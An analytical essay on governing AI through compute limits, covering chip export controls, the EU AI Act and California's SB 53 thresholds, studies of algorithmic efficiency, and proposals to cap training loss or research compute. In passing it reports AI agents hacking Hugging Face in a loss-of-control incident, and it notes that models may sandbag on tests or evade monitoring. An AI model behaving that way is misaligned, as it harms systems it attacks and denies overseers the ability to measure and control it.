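If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, governments may want to keep the limit in place. Most proposals for doing so start with chips. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explained why in a 2024 paper, "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence". Developers need compute, data and algorithms. Anyone who obtains data or algorithms can easily copy them, but chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them and sellers can refuse to supply them. Chip production also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

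### Controlling an input that is not the bottleneck

These are reasons to think that governments *can* control compute, but they don't show that compute is what limits AI. In the earlier example, when the laboratory's staff propose 20 ideas a month and its chips could test 64, ideas are the binding constraint. A regulator can't count or confiscate ideas, but it can still control the laboratory by taking away most of its chips. Removing half has no effect, because the rest could still test 32 ideas. Removing seven eighths leaves enough for only 8 tests and cuts output by 60%.

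A strict limit on compute could work even if critics are right that compute is not the bottleneck. A limit could also fail when compute is the bottleneck, because companies might hide chips or learn to manage with fewer.

The effect on risk also depends on what the rule limits. A cap on the size of a single training run would not limit the number of chips available to run copies of the finished model. A cap on the total stock of chips would, and it would also shrink any hardware overhang. If someone found a missing idea when there were half as many chips, they could run half as many copies. Limiting chips could therefore reduce the danger even if today's designs cannot lead to advanced AI. But the reduction would matter little if the new design needed as little compute as Byrnes expects, because halving 7 million copies would still leave 3.5 million.

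### The legal thresholds

The two best-known laws don't cap compute. They use training compute to decide which models deserve extra attention.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Legal effect | the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" | the model is a "frontier model" |
| Operations counted | pretraining, making artificial training data, fine-tuning | the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material changes |
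| Main duties | test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | publish a report on the model, report critical safety incidents |

The European threshold creates only a presumption, as the compliance company Secure Privacy notes. A developer can argue that its model is safe despite its size, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. California has a second tier for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, these companies must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Brookings says critical incidents must be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

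Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California adds the stages of training together. A company that uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning crosses the threshold, though neither stage would cross it alone. The definition does not mention failed experiments, or the training of a larger model whose output the new one learned from. If Nesov is right that Opus 4.8 owes part of its ability to Mythos 5, its official total could be low partly because some of the computing behind that ability went into training Mythos 5.

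An accident may go unreported even if the model exceeds the compute threshold. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires a report of a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

### Whether the thresholds catch the right models

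Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticised compute thresholds in a 2024 paper, "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Recent small models often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools, and a count of training operations does not reflect this. She preferred thresholds that change as the field advances, combined with an index of several kinds of risk.

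Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defended thresholds the same year, agreed that training compute is a crude measure of risk. But a developer can calculate it easily before training begins, while capability tests have to wait until a model exists. They recommended using compute only as a first filter. Regulators would look more closely at models above the threshold, then base any requirements on what those models can do.

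A first filter can acceptably catch some harmless models, because they only get a closer look. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because nobody may examine it. California's filter has done badly by this standard, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold, as Kaplan disclosed. Anthropic still has duties as a company if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but the duty to publish a report covers only the models above it.

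The European threshold is ten times lower and probably caught most of the same models. The disclosure is therefore strong evidence that California's number is too high, and weaker evidence against using a filter. Hooker's wider point still applies, because any fixed number goes out of date as methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes the same complaint and assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, or rises 1.7-fold a year. Most estimates described earlier are higher. The time until 10^25 operations achieve what 10^26 achieve today is

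years = ln(10) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

| Yearly gain | Basis | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Reason Foundation | 4.4 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 |
| 16-fold | Scher's median, for developers catching up | 0.8 |

SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the threshold each year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. On December 7, 2026, a member of the California Assembly introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold to 10^25 and place outside evaluators inside the companies (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). At the chip price assumed earlier, a training run of that size costs about $21 million, so the lower threshold would still exempt most universities and small companies. Based on the table, it might need lowering again within one to four years.

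Outdated thresholds are a bigger problem for international agreements that depend on monitoring chips. backslashN's example is Plan A, a proposal to let developers publish better training methods because monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. Such a cluster would be under 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so monitors would have to look for clusters much smaller than those now in the news. If methods then became three times as efficient, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 97 days.

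### The study of 36 innovations

A cap on computing power might stay effective for longer if it also slowed the search for better methods. To investigate this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

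Many took very little computing power. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations, and a single H100 could repeat them in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware at once. For example, ZeRO, which divides a model's training among many chips, used hardware with a speed of about 50,000 teraFLOP per second.

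Barnett then examined how many of the innovations would have stayed within various compute caps. Either a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100s per developer would have ruled out only about half. Both limits are extremely strict by today's standards, and Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

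The result is good evidence that researchers can invent useful methods with little compute, but weaker evidence that they could have recognised which methods were useful. The Transformer's advantage was large only in large runs, so if runs had been capped at the size of GPT-2's, somebody could have invented it without ever learning how good it was. Barnett's figures leave out most of the follow-up tests that show how good a method is, as well as unpublished failed experiments. If these are a large part of research, as Anthropic's spending suggests, a cap would have slowed progress more than one would estimate by counting innovations.

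Counting innovations also gives a method that saves 2% of the compute the same weight as one that saves 90%. The list covers only pretraining methods in open models, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and the secret methods of the leading American companies.

There are also reasons to expect caps to do less. Researchers with little compute would probably run smaller experiments and end failing ones sooner. Barnett suggests that they might also switch to methods that help small AI systems most. A cap could then speed up the kind of progress that makes caps harder to enforce.

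Experiments are also getting larger. The number of operations used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed a negligible amount. If that continues, the median will reach about 10^24 operations by 2028, on hardware equal to roughly 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow research considerably, but it would be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train leading models in 2025. The thresholds now in law are above 10^24 and would hardly affect experiments even if governments turned them into caps.

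### American chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the terms several times. These restrictions are the closest thing to a real test of what happens when developers get less compute. The test is imperfect because Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close that gap. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

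Chinese models have stayed behind American ones, but not by much. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Such a lag is roughly what a moderate shortage of compute would produce. If two developers have equally good methods and one has k times less compute, then

lag in months = 12 × ln(k) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

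Training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a seven-month lag corresponds to having 4.5 times less compute, and a tenfold shortage to a lag of about 11 months. Under the formula, a shortage by a fixed factor causes a fixed delay, so the weaker developer falls further behind only if its compute also grows more slowly.

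However, the controls may have caused little of the actual lag. Chinese companies also had less money to spend, and nobody can observe how they would have done with unlimited chips. But distillation from American models has helped them keep up, so the chip shortage may have hurt them more than the lag suggests. Barnett infers from the 36 innovations that the controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in China, because the hardware already there is probably sufficient. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations Barnett found in its V3 model, although that count may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work.

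The clearest sign that compute matters is a report about Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. In November 2026 The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas chips entirely. This is the doubling test in reverse. If losing those chips would halve Moonshot's rate of releases, compute is a binding constraint on the company, or at least would become one.

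But the forecast comes from people who may have an interest in the policy, and the rate of releases is a poor measure of progress, because a model that takes twice as long may also improve more. American companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. If Moonshot does slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was a lack of chips or a lack of training data from American models.

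Delaying the second-place developer has mixed effects on existential risk. It gives the leader more time to be careful, though nothing makes the leader use the time that way. It slows the development of the most capable systems only if the leader was hurrying for fear of being overtaken.

### Limiting the loss instead

Since better methods weaken any limit on compute, OpenAI has proposed limiting a measure of the model itself. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, that they would not pass until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which ones. A loss of 0.69 represents about the same uncertainty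 as a choice between two equally likely tokens, compared with 2.47 for GPT-4o.

If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations, it can go further under a compute limit but not under a loss limit. Mowshowitz relays a comment that this makes loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration.

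Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company's system splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 180, the losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67. The second model would appear to have passed Pachocki's danger zone while the first was still far from it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also think an outside body could quite easily create a shared test for all the companies.

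Anthropic's objections are harder to answer. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but lists three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises his reply. First, loss does not reflect the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3, so the limit would have stopped the less capable model first. Second, a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

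Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of the second problem. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a developer makes a model that never produces the letter Z, p is zero wherever a Z occurs and the loss is infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice this trick immediately, but subtler ones might require inspectors to read the training code and retrain the model to find out what it can do.

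They also point out that a limit on loss leaves companies free to develop better methods that they can't yet use. If methods improve threefold in a year of waiting and a company's chips grow 2.5-fold, its first run after the limit ends can have 7.5 times as much effective compute as its last run before the limit. Someone could also steal the unused methods. Even so, the three support the proposal, because a year's delay is worth having unless the harm from the rush afterwards outweighs the benefit of the delay. They would prefer it to also restrict research on new methods. They find it plausible that further training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, in which case a limit on loss would come too late to prevent that.

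Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measure the danger more directly than compute or loss, but they are harder to measure, and a model that can tell when people are testing it might deliberately do badly. Loss has the advantage that a developer can measure it before the model has learned to act as an agent. It is probably best to use several measures and let any one of them trigger closer inspection, since a company would then have to evade all of them.

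### Limiting research compute

Another approach is to limit only the chips that companies use to improve AI. SB 27, a second California bill of December 7, 2026, would cap the share of compute that the five fastest-moving laboratories may use for self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

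Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition of what counts as improving AI, meant to hold up even when companies relabel their work to avoid it. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They also think regulators can ignore activities that use little compute. This exemption makes the rule easier to apply, but Barnett's list suggests that it would cover some useful inventions.

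How well such a cap works depends on how far labour can replace experiments, and so does the likelihood of an intelligence explosion. By the formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic, halving the compute for experiments while labour stays the same would slow the improvement of methods by 27%. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, the slowdown would be 50%. A cap on experiments is therefore most effective if the sceptics of an explosion are right, and least effective in the case people fear most, where AI researchers need few experiments.

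Including the chips that run the AI researchers in the limit would largely solve this problem. Halving research compute would then halve the number of these researchers as well. If AI does nearly all the research, the pace of research would halve whichever formula is right, at least at first. The law would have to count a company's own coding agents as research, even when the company calls their work ordinary engineering.

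A cap on the *share* of compute used for research also weakens as companies buy more chips. A company allowed to use 20% of its chips for research can double its research compute by doubling its total, and companies are already buying chips at about that pace. The state would have to keep lowering the share to hold research compute steady. Mowshowitz reads SB 27 as also allowing limits on how fast, and even how far, capability may advance. Those limits would not depend on the number of chips, but they would again require measuring capability, which is difficult.
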